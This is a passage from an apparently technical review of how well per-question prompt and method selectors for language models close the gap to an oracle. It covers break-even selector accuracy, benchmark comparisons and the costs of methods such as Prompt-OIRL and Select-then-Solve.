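| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 66.6 | 74.1 | 39% |
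| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.1 | 65.6 | 75.2 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.0 | 55.2 | 72.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.7 | 42.0 | 55.7 | 43% |

(Zhou and colleagues print 46.5% as Qwen3-Max's best single score, but that figure weights the benchmarks equally. Counting every question equally, as for the other models, gives 51.0%, which also matches the gap they report.)

Choosing the best method for each benchmark averages about 57%, four points more than the trained router. For Qwen3-30B, more than half of the improvement comes from using the code-writing method for programming problems. These figures are somewhat too high, because each benchmark's method was chosen as the best of five on the same 50 to 100 questions used to score it. Even so, a simple rule for each task type may do as well as a router that examines every question.

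*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (August 2026) found the same pattern in choosing between models. Using the best model for each task type closed about 60% of the oracle gap.

*The Routing Plateau*, from June 2026, compared 21 routing methods. Their accuracy levelled off below that of an oracle that chose the best of nine models for each question. If many different methods level off at a similar accuracy, the limit may be how well a question's text predicts which model will succeed, rather than the design of any one router.

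### Why picking within a task is hard

A selector has to be right fairly often just to break even. Suppose prompt A is the best single prompt. Let $a$ be the share of questions that only A solves and $b$ the share that only prompt B solves, so the oracle gap is $b$. If the selector picks the right prompt on a share $h$ of both kinds of question, its gain over always using A is

$$hb - (1-h)a$$

This is positive only if $h$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$. If A alone solves 15% of the questions and B alone solves 10%, the selector must be right on 60% of these questions to match always using A. At 70%, it gains 2.5 points, a quarter of the gap, and at 80% it gains half. Closing 17% of the gap, as Prompt-OIRL did with six prompts, would take a success rate of about 67% in this example.

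The break-even rate is higher when one prompt is clearly better. From Mitra and Mahmud's counts of questions won and lost, it would be 53% for the two Hearsay prompts with GPT-4o mini but 86% for the two IFBench prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini. A selector can reduce its losses by switching away from prompt A only when it is confident, but then it misses most of the gain.

Such success rates may be hard to reach, because neither Cao and colleagues nor the Wharton group found a reliable way to predict which wording would help. The training labels are also noisy when each one comes from a single answer, as in Xu and Wu's comparison.

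There is less evidence on wording alone than on models or methods. Prompt-OIRL compared its selector with the best prompt for each dataset and model, so its 4.5-point gain is within a task, but it may depend on near-copies in the data. None of the selector studies here estimated the one-prompt ceiling. Their oracles count lucky answers as successes, so a selector that closes 17% of the measured gap closes a larger share of the gap that could actually be closed. It is also unknown how much of a gap between paraphrased instructions would remain after each task type got its own prompt, or whether any of these selectors would help the strongest models of late 2026.

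### What the gains cost

The table lists each method's gain and cost. Gains are in percentage points over the best task-level prompt or fixed method reported. Where the table gives one number for a gain, it is an average over the tests.

| Method | Gain | Answers per new question | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-OIRL | 4.5 | 1 | 36,000 to 90,000 scored answers per model and dataset |
| Instance-adaptive, sequential | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | Tuned thresholds and access to the model's internals |
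| Instance-adaptive, voting | 2.3 | 9 | Access to the model's internals |
| QPO | 4.5 | 1, plus a prompt from GPT-2 | About 18,000 scored answers |
| TRPrompt | −1.1 to 3.8 | 1, plus a written prompt | 48 to 72 hours of training |
| TATRA | −7.7 to 2.8 | 165 | None |
| Select-then-Solve | 2.8 | 1 to 45 model calls | A trained router |

Prompt-OIRL takes little compute to run because the predictor needs only embeddings and the model answers each question once, but it needs a lot of training data. On the word problems, the selector beat the best single prompt by 13 points when trained on 15,000 questions and by 6.5 points when trained on 1,500. Few teams have 15,000 training questions for their own task.

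Select-then-Solve has the opposite problem, because the methods it chooses between use different numbers of tokens. ReAct used four times as many tokens as direct answering, and the criticise-and-revise method used 9.4 times as many. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, criticise-and-revise raised GPT-5's accuracy by two percentage points, or one question out of 50.

The natural comparison for a method that uses several answers is a majority vote over the same number of answers to one good prompt. In Bahuguna's GPQA experiment, a vote over 64 answers to an unchanged prompt beat a single answer by about two points with Qwen 2.5 7B and four with Llama 3 8B, similar to the gains in the table. But in tests by Faghih and colleagues, a majority vote over paraphrases lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Varying the wording did make at least one success more likely, which is useful only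 if someone can check the answers.

For BERT, combining prompts with learned weights worked better than plain averaging, so a fair comparison on current models would include a weighted vote alongside a selector and repeated sampling, with the same number of answers per question for each. If each method gets only one answer, voting is impossible, and the comparison is between a selector and the best single prompt for the task.
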